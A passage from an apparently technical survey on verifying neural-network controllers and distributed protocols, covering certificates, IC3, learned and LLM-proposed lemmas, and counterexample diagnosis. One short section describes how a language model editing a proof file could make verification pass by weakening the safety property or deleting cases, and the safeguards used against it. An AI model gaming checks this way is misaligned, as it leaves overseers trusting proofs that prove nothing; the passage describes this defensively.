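where the sum runs over the agent itself and its neighbours, dᵢ is an outside disturbance and ψ is a constant. The gains γᵢⱼ are positive, and for each agent they add up to at most 1 − ε for some fixed ε above 0. Let V be the largest of all the Vᵢ, and suppose no disturbance is larger than d. The inequality then gives a next value of V of at most (1 − ε)V + ψd. Repeating the step shows that V shrinks towards a level of at most ψd/ε, and the number of agents appears nowhere in this bound. If the resulting limit on the error in spacing is smaller than the gap between vehicles, it also rules out collisions.

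A certificate from one system is valid in another if each agent in the new system has a counterpart in the old one with the same dynamics and matching neighbours. The definition by Zhou and colleagues also requires different agents to have different counterparts. Read literally, this rules out transferring a certificate to a larger system, which was the purpose of the definition. For a column of identical followers, using the same function V and the same gains for all of them avoids the problem. A single inequality about a follower and the vehicle ahead then covers a column of any length, with separate checks at the front.

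A finite check can cover a continuum of different agents, much as checking a small instance can be enough for a protocol. Suppose the agents' dynamics depend linearly on some parameters, such as the last-layer weights of a learned model, and each V is convex. Then it is enough to check the inequality at the corners of the parameter region. The next state for any other parameters in the region is a weighted average of the next states at the corners, and a convex function of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values.

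The experiments compared full training and verification with a method that first reduces the network of agents to a smaller one. Times are in seconds, with a limit of four hours:

| System | Agents | Full | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 | 1,773 | 1,108 |
| Vehicles | 50 | timed out | 1,108 |
| Drones | 6 | timed out | 1,200 |
| Drones | 20 | timed out | 1,210 |
| Power inverters | 10 | timed out | 920 |
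| Power inverters | 50 | timed out | 1,051 |

The time hardly changes with the number of agents, as expected if the reduced problem stays the same size. The method is therefore useful only when most agents are alike. The researchers also tested adding agents to a verified system. If the old agents don't react to the new ones, only the new ones need checking. When five vehicles were added to a verified group of five, this cut verification from 236 seconds to 61, but total time fell only from 1,868 seconds to 1,653 because training took most of it.

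The proofs use neural networks that approximate the dynamics. To account for the approximation error, Zhou and colleagues measure it on a grid, add a bound for the points in between, and tighten the inequality accordingly. But in the resting state with no disturbance, every V is 0, so the tightened inequality would require V to be negative at the next step, which is impossible. A check therefore has to leave out a small area around the resting state, so the proof shows that deviations become small, but not that they vanish.

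*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds safety by giving each agent a barrier function hᵢ that is positive on the safe side. The rate of change of hᵢ must be at least Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ, where μᵢⱼ is never negative for a neighbour j. When hᵢ reaches 0 while the neighbours' functions are at least 0, this sum is also at least 0, so hᵢ cannot fall further. The paper simulates four robots in formation and a leading vehicle with three followers. Its definition for reusing certificates has the same restriction on size as before.

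### Between control steps

A protocol has no states between its steps, but a vehicle keeps moving between its controller's readings. Most digital controllers hold each output constant until the next reading, which is called sample-and-hold. An invariant proved only for the sampling times does not cover the motion between them.

In the three-variable example this does no harm, because the speed is constant during a step, so the position stays between its values at the start and end. If both are at most 1, the position never exceeds 1 during the step. If the network set the acceleration instead, the position could exceed 1 during a step even if it were at most 1 at both ends. Suppose the object is at x = 1 with speed 0.5 and the controller applies an acceleration of −10 for 0.1 seconds. The object reaches 1.0125 halfway through the step and returns to exactly 1 at the end.

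A simple remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property at the sampling times. If the state never moves faster than M and the controller acts every T seconds, the state is always within MT/2 of where it was at the last sample or will be at the next. So keeping every sampled state at least MT/2 away from the unsafe states is enough to ensure safety between samples. With M = 0.5 and T = 0.1, this distance is 0.025, twice what the example needs. In a proof graph, only the safety property needs this extra check. The other lemmas can fail between samples without affecting the induction, as long as they hold at every sample.

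Zhou and colleagues handle continuous time by adding a margin to the barrier condition itself. They check the condition for a straight-line step of length T and require it to hold with at least

½T(L_h·L_x + L_r)M + L_h·e

to spare. Here M is again the top speed, and e is the error of the learned model. L_h, L_x and L_r limit how fast the barrier function, the velocity and the barrier's rate of change can vary with the state. The first term covers the error of the straight-line step and shrinks in proportion to T. The second covers the model error, but the printed formula uses only the largest error found at grid points. It leaves out the allowance for points in between that the 2025 method includes.

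The theorem also concerns a controller that reacts at every instant, so a sample-and-hold controller needs a further argument. This difference can change the result of an analysis. immrax, another tool in the ARCH-COMP contest, supports only controllers that react continuously. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that immrax analysed a different version of the problem, which led to different results on two of the twelve benchmarks, a pendulum and a rotating rigid body.

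### What current tools can handle

The 2026 contest used the same twelve benchmarks and four tools. Its systems have up to twelve state variables, and the controllers are small, typically with two to five layers of 20 to 256 neurons. CORA proved 14 of its 23 problem instances, one of them only for a smaller set of starting states. It refuted seven and left two undecided. Some of its results, as reported by Sasaki and colleagues, are:

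| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33 |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted | 7 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | undecided | 95 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 10 s | proved for fewer starting states | 227 |
| Robot, standard training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 412 |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2 |

The number of variables doesn't predict difficulty well here. A uniform grid with 40 cells per side would need about 10¹⁹ cells for the quadrotor, yet CORA finished in half a minute because it follows only the states the system can reach from a fairly small starting set. The spacecraft has a third as many variables, but it can start anywhere in a square 36 metres wide, and CORA's computed sets grew out of control within the 40 seconds. For the cart, the CORA run used only 40% of each variable's starting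 range, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

The two robot controllers have the same architecture. The standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The proof for the robust controller was about 180 times faster, and CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly for the standard one. A likely reason is that training on sets leads to tighter bounds and therefore a smaller K.

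Every benchmark has a time limit, so these proofs don't establish invariants. Harapanahalli and Coogan do prove invariants, and their single-point check avoids the cell count, but they train the controller together with its invariant.

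## Where candidate lemmas come from

The methods described so far mostly check lemmas already supplied to them. A proposed lemma may be too strong, meaning that the system can reach a state where it is false, so no valid proof can contain it. It may also be too weak, in which case it is true but still allows the counterexample it was meant to exclude.

### Working backwards by hand

In the three-variable example, the states that break S (x ≤ 1) in one step are those with x + 0.1v > 1, and L1 excludes exactly those states. If S is true, a lemma obtained this way can't be too strong, because a system that reached a state violating L1 would violate S one step later. As with protocols, the drawback is that going back one step at a time may never end.

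A person can skip ahead by guessing a stronger lemma, such as x + 0.2v ≤ 1. The verifier then has a smaller region to cover, but the network contract tightens from a ≤ 10(1 − x′) to a ≤ 5(1 − x′). The controller with a margin of 0.1 outputs 10(0.9 − x′), clamped to between −2 and 2. From rest at x = 0.5, it first sets the speed to 2, and a step later the object is at 0.7, still with speed 2. There x + 0.2v is 1.1, so the stronger lemma is false although the controller is safe. L1 holds in the same state, with a value of 0.9. Two simulated steps were enough to refute the stronger lemma, so it is worth running simulations before calling a verifier.

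### Routine lemmas

For distributed protocols, a tool can write some of the lemmas without searching for them. Kondo, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, divides invariants into two classes. Regular invariants have one of a few simple forms, and protocol invariants describe the relationships between computers that make the protocol work. The user finds the protocol invariants on a simplified version of the protocol, where sending and receiving a message is a single step. Kondo then generates the regular invariants for the version with messages in transit. A later tool, Basilisk, generates provenance invariants, which link a value in a computer's memory to the step that must have produced it.

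In SimpleConsensus, the lemma that every received vote has a matching message is routine in this sense, while the lemma that no server votes for two candidates expresses the protocol's central idea. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 lemmas for a protocol used in MongoDB's replication, and they divide in a similar way. Eight concern one server at a time, and the paper's tool found such lemmas quickly. Three relate servers to quorums, and these were the hardest to find.

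Controllers have routine lemmas too. In the three-variable example, L2 follows from the wall, L3 from the clamp and L4 from the halving of y. A program could derive each by interval arithmetic on a single update formula. L1 is different because it relates position to speed and holds only if training went well.

We can classify a lemma by checking whether it still holds when the network's output is replaced by an arbitrary number within its clamp. If it does, a tool can generate the lemma without analyzing the network. L2, L3 and L4 pass this test, while L1, S and the maze lemmas fail it. A lemma's form doesn't determine its class, since all four maze lemmas are simple ranges but each depends on what the network does near an edge.

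### Searching a grammar

When nobody knows the remaining lemmas, a program can enumerate candidates. Endive, like Scimitar, builds them from the user's list of simple statements (the grammar), but it has no proof graph to narrow the search. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, endive found invariants for 24 of 28 protocols. It failed on the MongoDB protocol even with a hand-made list of 38 statements. The choice of grammar therefore matters most, and writing a good one can take much of the insight that the search was supposed to replace.

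For real-valued variables, a natural grammar consists of linear inequalities, but their coefficients can take any value. Suppose a program tries px + qv + ry ≤ c with each of the four numbers a multiple of 0.1 between −1 and 1. There are 21⁴ = 194,481 candidates, including L1. The slice of S contains only x and v, so dropping y leaves 9,261. But if the controller acted every 0.15 seconds instead of every 0.1, the exact lemma would be x + 0.15v ≤ 1, which is not on the list. A list with smaller steps could include it but would be much longer. A solver that treats the coefficients as unknowns needs no list, but its formulas are harder to solve.

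### IC3 and the problem of blocking a point

IC3, the algorithm that Bradley's introduction explains, doesn't look for the whole invariant at once. It keeps a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ is the initial condition, and Fᵢ holds in every state the system can reach in at most i steps. Each later frame starts out as the safety property alone, and the algorithm strengthens it as follows:

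1. Look in the last frame for a state from which one step violates the safety property.
2. If there is one, look for a predecessor in the frame before, then for a predecessor of that state, and so on. If this search arrives at F₀, the system is unsafe.
3. If some state has no predecessor in the preceding frame, block it by adding a lemma that excludes it. The lemma must hold initially, and every step from a state satisfying both the preceding frame and the lemma must preserve the lemma.
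4. When the last frame contains no more bad states, add a new frame and copy into it every lemma that still holds after one more step.
5. Stop when two neighbouring frames are equal. Their common condition is an inductive invariant.

The counter from the beginning illustrates the loop. The property is "s is not 5", and the only bad state in F₁ is 4. The initial state 0 leads to 1, so 4 has no predecessor in F₀, and IC3 can block it with "s is not 4". This lemma carries over to F₂, because no step leads to 4. The two frames are then equal, and the invariant is "s is neither 4 nor 5".

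Blocking 4 with "s is at most 1" would also pass the check in step 3, since one step from 0 leads only to 1. But 1 leads to 2, so this lemma doesn't carry over to F₂, where IC3 has to block 4 again. The bad guess adds a round but never gets into the invariant.

In hardware, a state is a list of bits. IC3 generalises a blocked state by dropping bits from its description as long as the lemma still passes the check, and each dropped bit doubles the number of states the lemma excludes. Real-valued states cannot be generalised this way because they have no bits to drop.

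The closest equivalent is to widen the point into a box. For the controller with margin 0.1, IC3 could generalise x = 1, v = 1 to the lemma that the object never has x > 0.9 and v > 0 together. A second lemma is also needed, that the object never has x > 0.8 and v > 1 together. With S and the clamp, these two lemmas imply x + 0.1v ≤ 1, so they can replace L1 as the support for S. Both follow from the controller's formula, which gives a negative speed when x > 0.9 and a speed below 1 when x > 0.8.

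If the margin is m, this staircase needs about 0.2/m boxes, so a margin of 0.01 requires about 20 boxes. With no margin the staircase never ends, because the controller that outputs 10(1 − x′) can reach every point of the line x + 0.1v = 1 with v between 0 and 2, and any box that covers part of the line's far side without touching the line leaves a gap. A single sloping lemma such as L1 closes the gap, and a solver can get its slope from the environment's formula. Cimatti and colleagues adapted IC3 to infinite state spaces by recording only which conditions from a given list each state satisfies. Their method can use a sloping boundary only if the list contains it or the tool adds it later.

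### Training a network to be the invariant

A neural network can represent a boundary that nobody has written down. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies this idea to hardware designs. Its network V assigns an integer to each state, and the invariant is the set of states where V is at most some threshold κ. Every initial state must lie in this set, and no step from inside it may increase V, so the system cannot leave. From a violating state, every step must lower V by at least 1. A run that has violated the property once counts as violating from then on, so V would have to fall forever, which is impossible with finitely many states. The set therefore contains no violating state.

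The training alternates between two solvers. The first finds weights that meet the conditions on a set of sample steps, which starts empty. The second searches all the states for a violation, and the program adds each one it finds to the samples. If no weights fit the samples, the program adds a neuron and tries again. V starts as a linear function. In the experiments, linear functions alone were enough to complete 48% of the 634 tasks, while the full procedure completed 87%.

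On the 206 tasks that concerned only safety, the method solved 190, while the established hardware checkers ABC and nuXmv solved all 206. All 16 failures came from a single design. On the 209 tasks that also required something good to happen eventually, the method solved 172, more than any other tool, and nuXmv came second with 154. For safety alone, these results give no reason to prefer a learned invariant to older methods. The tasks were also all circuits whose registers hold integers, so the results don't show how well training would work on a vehicle.

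Abate describes the same alternation for physical systems, training networks on samples and using SMT queries to extend the result to all states. He also distinguishes two kinds of certificate. One shows that every state has a suitable action but leaves the choice of action for later, so it doesn't prove a given learned controller safe. The other does, because it applies to a particular controller, which some methods train together with the certificate.

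A learned certificate also fits awkwardly into a proof graph. It is a single lemma that depends on every variable, so its slice excludes none, and a failed check returns a point without showing which part of the argument is wrong. Training a small network for each lemma, using only the variables in its slice, would keep the graph useful, but someone would still have to decide how many lemmas to use and which variables each one needs.

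### Computing what any controller could keep safe

In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute the maximal controlled invariant set instead of guessing it. A set is controlled invariant if every state in it has an available action that keeps the system in the set, and the maximal one is the union of all such sets. In their problem, the neural network is part of the environment model, where it corrects a simple physical formula, and the controller is not fixed in advance.

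The algorithm starts with the whole permitted region as a single box. It keeps a box if one action sends all of it into the current set. Otherwise it cuts the box in half, or discards it if it is too small to cut. It repeats this process until nothing changes. To avoid trying infinitely many actions, the algorithm encloses the next state in a box whose edges depend linearly on the action. Whether this box fits inside the current set can change only when an edge crosses a grid line. These crossings divide the possible actions into finitely many regions, so the algorithm needs to test only one action from each.

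A second computation works from the outside and collects boxes from which every action leads out of the permitted region or into a box already collected. Ye and colleagues prove that both computations end and that the true maximal set lies between the two results.

The outer result is more directly useful for lemma search. It rules out states in the losing set, from which no available action can avoid an unsafe state later. An invariant for any controller must exclude these states, so a program can reject a candidate that contains one without running the controller. In the three-variable example, the losing states with x ≤ 1 are exactly those with x + 0.1v > 1. From every other state with x ≤ 1, a controller can stay safe by outputting 0. L1 is therefore the weakest lemma that could work for any controller with these outputs.

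The inner result is a candidate invariant, but it needs the same proof as any other candidate because the controller being verified may not choose the actions that keep the system inside it.

### Fitting the controller to the invariant

If the controller isn't final yet, a designer can choose the invariant first and train the network to respect it. Harapanahalli and Coogan do this for continuous-time systems. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and no trajectory can leave it if the motion on every face points inwards or along the face. Bounding the motion across each face gives 2n numbers. These are the components of one velocity vector in a larger system that tracks the lower and upper corners of the box, so a check at a single point in that system can cover the whole boundary.

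The method handles sloping faces by adding variables. For example, with a new variable for x + 0.1v, the boundary of L1 becomes an upper limit on that variable. A region with flat faces in the original space is then a box in the larger one. The number of bounds grows with the number of faces, not the number of cells, which helps explain the reported results on systems with more than 50 state variables. In tests on two examples, the method was faster than existing approaches that sample states and train a Lyapunov function, a certificate normally used for stability.

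A designer who chooses x + 0.2v ≤ 1 must train the network to output at most 5(1 − x′), so the object slows down earlier than safety requires. Harapanahalli and Coogan reduce this restriction by adjusting the parameters of the larger system along with the controller's weights.

### Asking a language model

Language models can propose lemmas that fit no grammar. Cao and colleagues use one in IC3 at the step that generalises a blocked state. The model receives the protocol, a batch of bad states and a record of which earlier proposals held in reachable states, and it returns 10 to 15 candidates. TLC discards those that fail in a reachable state, and Apalache applies the check in step 3 of the IC3 loop. If the model never produces a usable lemma, the program can exclude the collected bad states one by one. This fallback guarantees an answer for a finite instance but would not help with a continuum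 of states.

A version of two-phase commit shows why the loop matters. When asked for the complete invariant, Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Each proposal had 13 to 26 lemmas. Many of the lemmas were correct, but the proposals often included the claim that an abort signal goes out only if some node has not voted yes. That is false because a node can vote yes and then crash. The solver's counterexample applied to the whole conjunction and didn't identify the faulty lemma. When the same model was used inside IC3, two calls were enough, and the program finished in 171 seconds. One of the model's lemmas was that an abort signal has gone to every node or to none.

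The test covered 29 protocols, with a limit of ten minutes each and two hours for the two hardest:

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3 with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO, which adds symmetry to IC3 | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS, an exhaustive search over templates | 17 of 29 |

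The weaker model inside IC3 beat the stronger model working alone, which suggests that much of the success comes from the loop. IC3PO, which uses no language model, was often faster on the protocols it could solve. The gain was clearest on the two hardest protocols, one from MongoDB and a version of Paxos, which only IC3 with Claude Opus 4.6 solved. The MongoDB protocol took 75 minutes, most of it spent on checking. All these searches used finite instances, so Cao and colleagues also used TLAPS to check proofs that the invariants hold for any number of servers. Language models wrote most of the proofs, including one of more than 3,000 lines.

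*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) takes the invariant as given and seeks a different kind of lemma. When TLAPS cannot prove a claim directly, a model suggests simpler claims. TLAPS checks that these imply the original, and the program repeats the process on each one. On 26 proofs that a protocol's invariant is inductive, a purely symbolic method succeeded in 10. With the splitting step added, it succeeded in 10 to 13, depending on the model. Models that wrote whole proofs succeeded in at most four, failing mainly because of syntax errors. On 93 mathematical theorems, the symbolic method proved 49.5% and the combination up to 59.1%. The later success with TLAPS proofs suggests that newer models do much better, but that work used different protocols and methods and had some human help.

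For physical systems, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose a barrier function or a Lyapunov function, along with a control formula if the system needs one. A program splits the proposal into separate proof obligations and tests them on sample states. Most of the remaining obligations go to SMT solvers, and the rest go to the proof assistant Lean, where a language model writes and repairs the proofs.

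In one example, the state has two coordinates and the system's equations contain a cosine. The initial states lie within 0.6 of the origin and the unsafe ones within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model generated a control formula and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. SMT solvers proved that the control stays within its limits and that the function is at least 0 on the initial states and negative on the unsafe ones. The last obligation was to show that the motion on the circle always points inwards. No solver could prove or refute this in 30 seconds, but Lean accepted a proof that the function rises there at a rate of at least 0.3.

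The full method verified 81 of 105 systems with up to five proposals each, and 63 of those 81 needed only the first proposal. The total fell to 57 with SMT solvers alone and to 60 with Lean alone. Success varied with the source of the problem, from 66 of 80 systems taken from the literature to 8 of 14 new systems with many variables. Of 49 systems that the neural certificate tool FOSSIL 2.0 also supports, LLM2Cert verified 38 and FOSSIL 2.0 verified 8. Abate is a co-author of both.

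The controllers in these experiments are short formulas that the model wrote, so the results don't cover trained networks. The same method could in principle search for lemmas and prove the environment half of their obligations if a network contract replaced the formula.

### Why a wrong proposal is harmless, and when it isn't

None of these sources has to be reliable, because a false or useless lemma leaves some obligation unproved. Checking such lemmas can waste considerable time, though, since a single check for the MongoDB protocol sometimes took more than 400 seconds.

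This protection covers only the statement that the tool checks. A model allowed to edit the whole file could make a proof succeed by weakening S to x ≤ 2 or by removing an awkward case from the environment. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the definitions and the theorem, and let the model write only the proof. Their program also rejects proofs that contain nonstandard axioms or Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

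People also change the statement, usually to suit a solver. Five existing certificate tools together verified 19 of 51 systems under their own conditions, which may leave out a small area around the origin or accept a solver's numerical tolerance. LLM2Cert's developers rechecked the 19 certificates under the exact conditions, and only 11 passed. Some of the other eight may still be valid, since four ended in a "δ-satisfiable" answer, which may be a false alarm.

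A proof graph can also hide contradictions between lemmas. Suppose a model proposes both v ≥ 3 and v ≤ 2. No state satisfies both, so every step obligation that assumes them is valid, and the graph can show all these obligations as proved. Only the check on the initial states fails, and it is tempting to skip because it is usually trivial. If the initial condition is itself contradictory, even this check succeeds, so the tool should also confirm that at least one initial state exists.

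## Finding which lemma failed and why

Schultz and colleagues define validity separately for each action node in a proof graph, so a failed proof obligation identifies one lemma and one cell. The solver usually adds a counterexample, which consists of a state s in the cell and an action a within the network's proved bound, from which the environment can reach a state that violates the lemma.

Checking the whole invariant at once gives less information about a failure. When Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm refuted the invariant for the 2×128 maze network, it returned a cell without identifying which of the four limits fails there, and it stopped before examining 97 of the 257 cells it had created.

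### Three causes and how to test for them

The failure can have three causes:

| Cause | What is true of the counterexample |
|---|---|
| Loose bound | The network does not choose a in state s, and its real output keeps the lemma true |
| Missing lemma | The network's real output breaks the lemma from s, but the system never reaches s |
| Unsafe controller | The system can reach s, and the run goes on to break the safety property |

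The test that takes the least compute is to run the network on s and step the environment once with the real output f(s). If the environment is noisy, the solver must also search for a noise value that breaks the lemma.

If the lemma holds at s, the bound was too loose there. Other states in the cell may still violate the lemma, so the next step is to split the cell and check each piece. The obligation is proved only when every piece passes.

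If the lemma fails at s, then s is a real counterexample to induction. Splitting cells further will not help, because any sound bound on a cell containing s must include f(s), so the check fails however small the cell is. There are two ways to try to determine whether the system can reach s.

Simulation runs the system forwards from many initial states. A run will almost never hit s exactly, so the program should check whether any state breaks the lemma. One such state shows that the lemma is false, but not that the controller is unsafe. If the run continues and never breaks S, the lemma may only be too strong, as x + 0.2v ≤ 1 was. Breaking L1 does show that the controller is unsafe, because a state that breaks L1 always leads to one that breaks S.

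Backward search follows predecessors from s, as IC3 does, until it reaches an initial state or finds no more predecessors. In the second case, s is unreachable and the proof needs another lemma. A network verifier works with rounded numbers and cannot reliably decide whether an output equals a given value, so it should search for predecessors of a small box around s. A chain of boxes may not contain an actual run, so a simulation from the starting box has to confirm that it does.

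### A bound that is too loose

The three-variable example can show all three causes, with invented values for the network's outputs. In the cell where x is between 0.85 and 0.90, v is between 0.2 and 0.3, and y has its full range, the next position x′ is at most 0.93, so the contract a ≤ 10(1 − x′) holds throughout the cell if a is at most 0.7. The verifier returns an upper bound of 0.8 on a. The solver combines x = 0.90 and v = 0.3 with a = 0.8, which makes x′ + 0.1v′ equal to 1.01 and breaks L1.

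This counterexample has no value for y because the environment half of L1 doesn't contain y, so the test has to run the network at several values of y. If the largest output is 0.6, then x′ + 0.1v′ is at most 0.99 and L1 holds in these trials. That suggests a loose bound, but the trials don't cover the values of y between those tested.

Cutting the cell at x = 0.875 settles the matter:

- In the left half, x′ is at most 0.905, so a may be as high as 0.95. The old bound of 0.8 is still valid there and is now good enough.
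- In the right half, x′ can still reach 0.93 and the limit is still 0.7. This half passes because the verifier finds a tighter bound on the smaller cell, 0.65.

### A real violation

At the state (0.95, 0.3, 0), the next position is 0.98 and the contract allows an output of at most 0.2. Suppose the network outputs 0.4. Then x′ + 0.1v′ is 1.02, so L1 really does break. A simulation that starts at rest with x = 0.5 and y = 0 reaches this state in four steps:

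| Step | x | v | x + 0.1v | Network output | Highest output allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 1.02 | irrelevant | none is safe |
| 6 | 1.02 | | | | |

S fails at step 6, but the wrong output came at step 4. By step 5 the speed is already set, so no output can prevent the failure. Someone who watched only S might blame the output at step 5. L1 fails at step 5, immediately after the wrong output. The contract also shows the size of the error, an output of 0.4 where at most 0.2 was safe.

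### A missing lemma

Now suppose the network behaves well at y = 0, but the verifier finds that it outputs 0.5 at (0.95, 0.3, 0.6), where the limit is also 0.2. L1 fails when the test runs the network on that input, but this time no simulation violates L1.

Backward search shows why by establishing that the state is unreachable. Since y halves at every step, any predecessor would have y = 1.2, which L4 rules out. The state isn't an initial one either, because x is above 0.5. The lemma "x ≤ 0.5 or |y| ≤ 0.5" excludes it. This lemma holds at the start, when x is at most 0.5, and after every step, because L4 keeps |y| to at most 1 and the step halves it.

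The same search can take up to four steps if y is 0.1, because the earlier values, going backward, would have been 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6, which is impossible. If y is 0, going backward never leads to an impossible value, because doubling 0 gives 0.

### When the tests do not settle it

The tests can get stuck in two ways. First, every counterexample may come from a loose bound, while some cells still fail as they are split further. This happens when the margin is zero, but it can also happen when the margin is very small or the bad states are hard to find. Second, a verifier that runs out of time may not return a counterexample, and then sampling the cell is the only way to get a state to test.

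Sometimes a counterexample to induction is genuine, but nobody can connect it to an initial state or prove it unreachable. This is the case for the 2×128 maze network, whose safety beyond 50 steps is still open. The correct conclusion is that the lemma is unproved and the cause is unknown. A million simulations without a failure make an unsafe controller less likely, but they don't prove that the cause is a missing lemma.

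### How a missing lemma misleads

A counterexample at an unreachable state can lead an engineer to look for the fault in the wrong part of the system. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2026) discusses a leader election in which computers are arranged in a ring and each sends a vote containing its own ID to the next. A computer forwards votes with a higher ID than its own, discards those with a lower one, and becomes leader when its own ID comes back. A natural lemma is that if a vote is about to return to its sender, the sender has the highest ID. This lemma holds in every reachable state, but it is not inductive, because a step from an unreachable state that satisfies it can lead to a state that violates it.

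Suppose the ring runs from A to B to C and back to A, with IDs 2, 3 and 1. In the counterexample, A's vote is on its way to C. C correctly forwards it, so it is about to return to A even though B has a higher ID. The failed step is C's, but the state before it is impossible because B would have discarded the vote. The missing lemma is that every computer a vote has passed has a lower ID than the computer that first sent it.

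In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) study this problem in proofs about computer programs. Their example is binary search, which uses two markers, low and high, to narrow down a target's position in a sorted list. Three basic invariants limit the list's length and the two markers. Two more state that everything to the left of low is smaller than the target and everything to the right of high is larger. In the faulty proof, the last invariant wrongly includes the position of high itself.

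Without the basic invariants, a language model's diagnosis cites a position that the faulty invariant doesn't cover. With them, the counterexample is the list 1, 3, 5 with target 5 and both markers on the last element. The faulty invariant requires that element to be larger than 5, but it equals 5. A solver wouldn't cite a position outside the invariant, but it can return an impossible state like the one in the ring.

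Sun and colleagues use a dependency graph to order the repairs. It has an arrow from invariant u to invariant v if u is a prerequisite of v, meaning that every inductive set of invariants that contains v also contains u. In a proof graph, the same arrow means only that one particular proof of v assumed u. If L1 can be proved with or without S, a proof graph may have an arrow from S to L1, but the dependency graph will not. Invariants that are prerequisites of each other form a group with no order inside it.

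Finding the prerequisites takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 checks for n invariants, which is 31 for the three-variable example but about 550 billion for the 39 lemmas of AsyncRaft. The published algorithm also skips every set that contains a smaller inductive set, which would lose the arrows in the binary search example. The length invariant is inductive on its own, so the algorithm would never test it together with the limit on `low`. The actual run probably didn't skip these sets, because a cap of 256 checks per program accounts for all the reported savings.

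The researchers trained a language model to write a counterexample, an explanation and a repaired proof, and rewarded it for putting prerequisites first. They tested it on 471 problems from seven collections. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt and in the best of three, each with up to ten rounds of repair:

| Model | Each problem counts equally | Each collection counts equally |
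|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra training | 55.9 / 65.9 | 51.6 / 57.8 |
| Trained without the dependency reward | 53.7 / 67.9 | 51.0 / 61.4 |
| Trained with the dependency reward | 61.6 / 72.2 | 54.0 / 61.5 |

The dependency reward added 7.9 points in one attempt, but more than half the problems come from one collection. The gain shrinks to 3 points when each collection counts equally, and disappears over three attempts.

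In a separate test, other models tried to repair 118 hard failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of them when given the counterexamples and 31.4% when given an ordinary written diagnosis. The paper's headline gain of 64.3% is relative, reflecting a rise from 11.9% to 19.5% for a DeepSeek model. Counterexamples from the model trained without the dependency reward worked equally well for the DeepSeek model.

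Nobody checked whether these counterexamples were valid. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks many of its own. A language model writes a short query for Z3, and for failures that involve a loop invariant, the tool places the resulting values at the start of the loop body and verifies one pass. This corresponds to running the network on s. The language model then classifies the state as reachable or unreachable. It replaces the invariant in the first case and strengthens the proof in the second.

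In one program that finds the largest element of a list, the counterexample has the list [−1, −1] and a current maximum of 0. No element is 0, so the model correctly labels the state as impossible and the other invariants as too weak. The model's output doesn't prove this, but backward search can.

Yang and colleagues report that their tool solved 38% more tasks on average than AutoVerus, an earlier tool, at $0.04 per task with one of the models tested. The comparison somewhat favors the new tool because AutoVerus was designed for an older version of the verifier and performs worse on the current one. In a test on 187 proofs with one faulty invariant each, the new tool repaired 106 in a single attempt when it used ten counterexamples and 100 when it used one.

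These success rates are weak evidence about controllers, because all the proofs concern ordinary programs, but the same order of work applies. If L4 is missing from the three-variable proof, the verifier may return a violation at y = 7. An engineer could then retrain the network on inputs it never receives and miss the real fault at y = 0. Proving L2, L3 and L4 first, then using them to support the three-variable proof, avoids this. Asking the verifier for several counterexamples also helps, because if they all have |y| above 0.5, the pattern suggests which lemma is missing.

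### Which assumptions a proof used

When an obligation passes, it is useful to know which assumptions its proof used, because if a lemma later turns out to be false, only the proofs that used it have to be redone.

For the environment half, an SMT solver can often provide these dependencies as an unsatisfiable core. The solver receives a list of named conditions that together describe a violation. If they cannot all be true, it returns a contradictory subset. For S, the list contains S, all four lemmas, the update of x and the violation x′ > 1. L1, the update and the violation are enough for a contradiction, so S needs an arrow only from L1. A core may include unnecessary conditions. These can be found by removing one condition at a time and checking whether the rest are still contradictory. The result is a core from which no other condition can be removed, although a different order of removal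 may give a smaller one.

A core can also show that lemmas contradict each other, as when it contains only v ≥ 3 and v ≤ 2 and not the violation.

The network half needs a different method. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work with Marabou, a verifier that can write out a proof of its result. Marabou splits the problem by fixing ReLUs as active or inactive. In each branch it combines the network's equations into one equation of the form

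c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0,

where the x's are values inside the network, and shows that the left-hand side is always negative within the known bounds. This is a contradiction, so the branch contains no violation. Only the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients play a part. A program can therefore list the bounds used in the contradiction, then the bounds used to derive those, and discard the rest.

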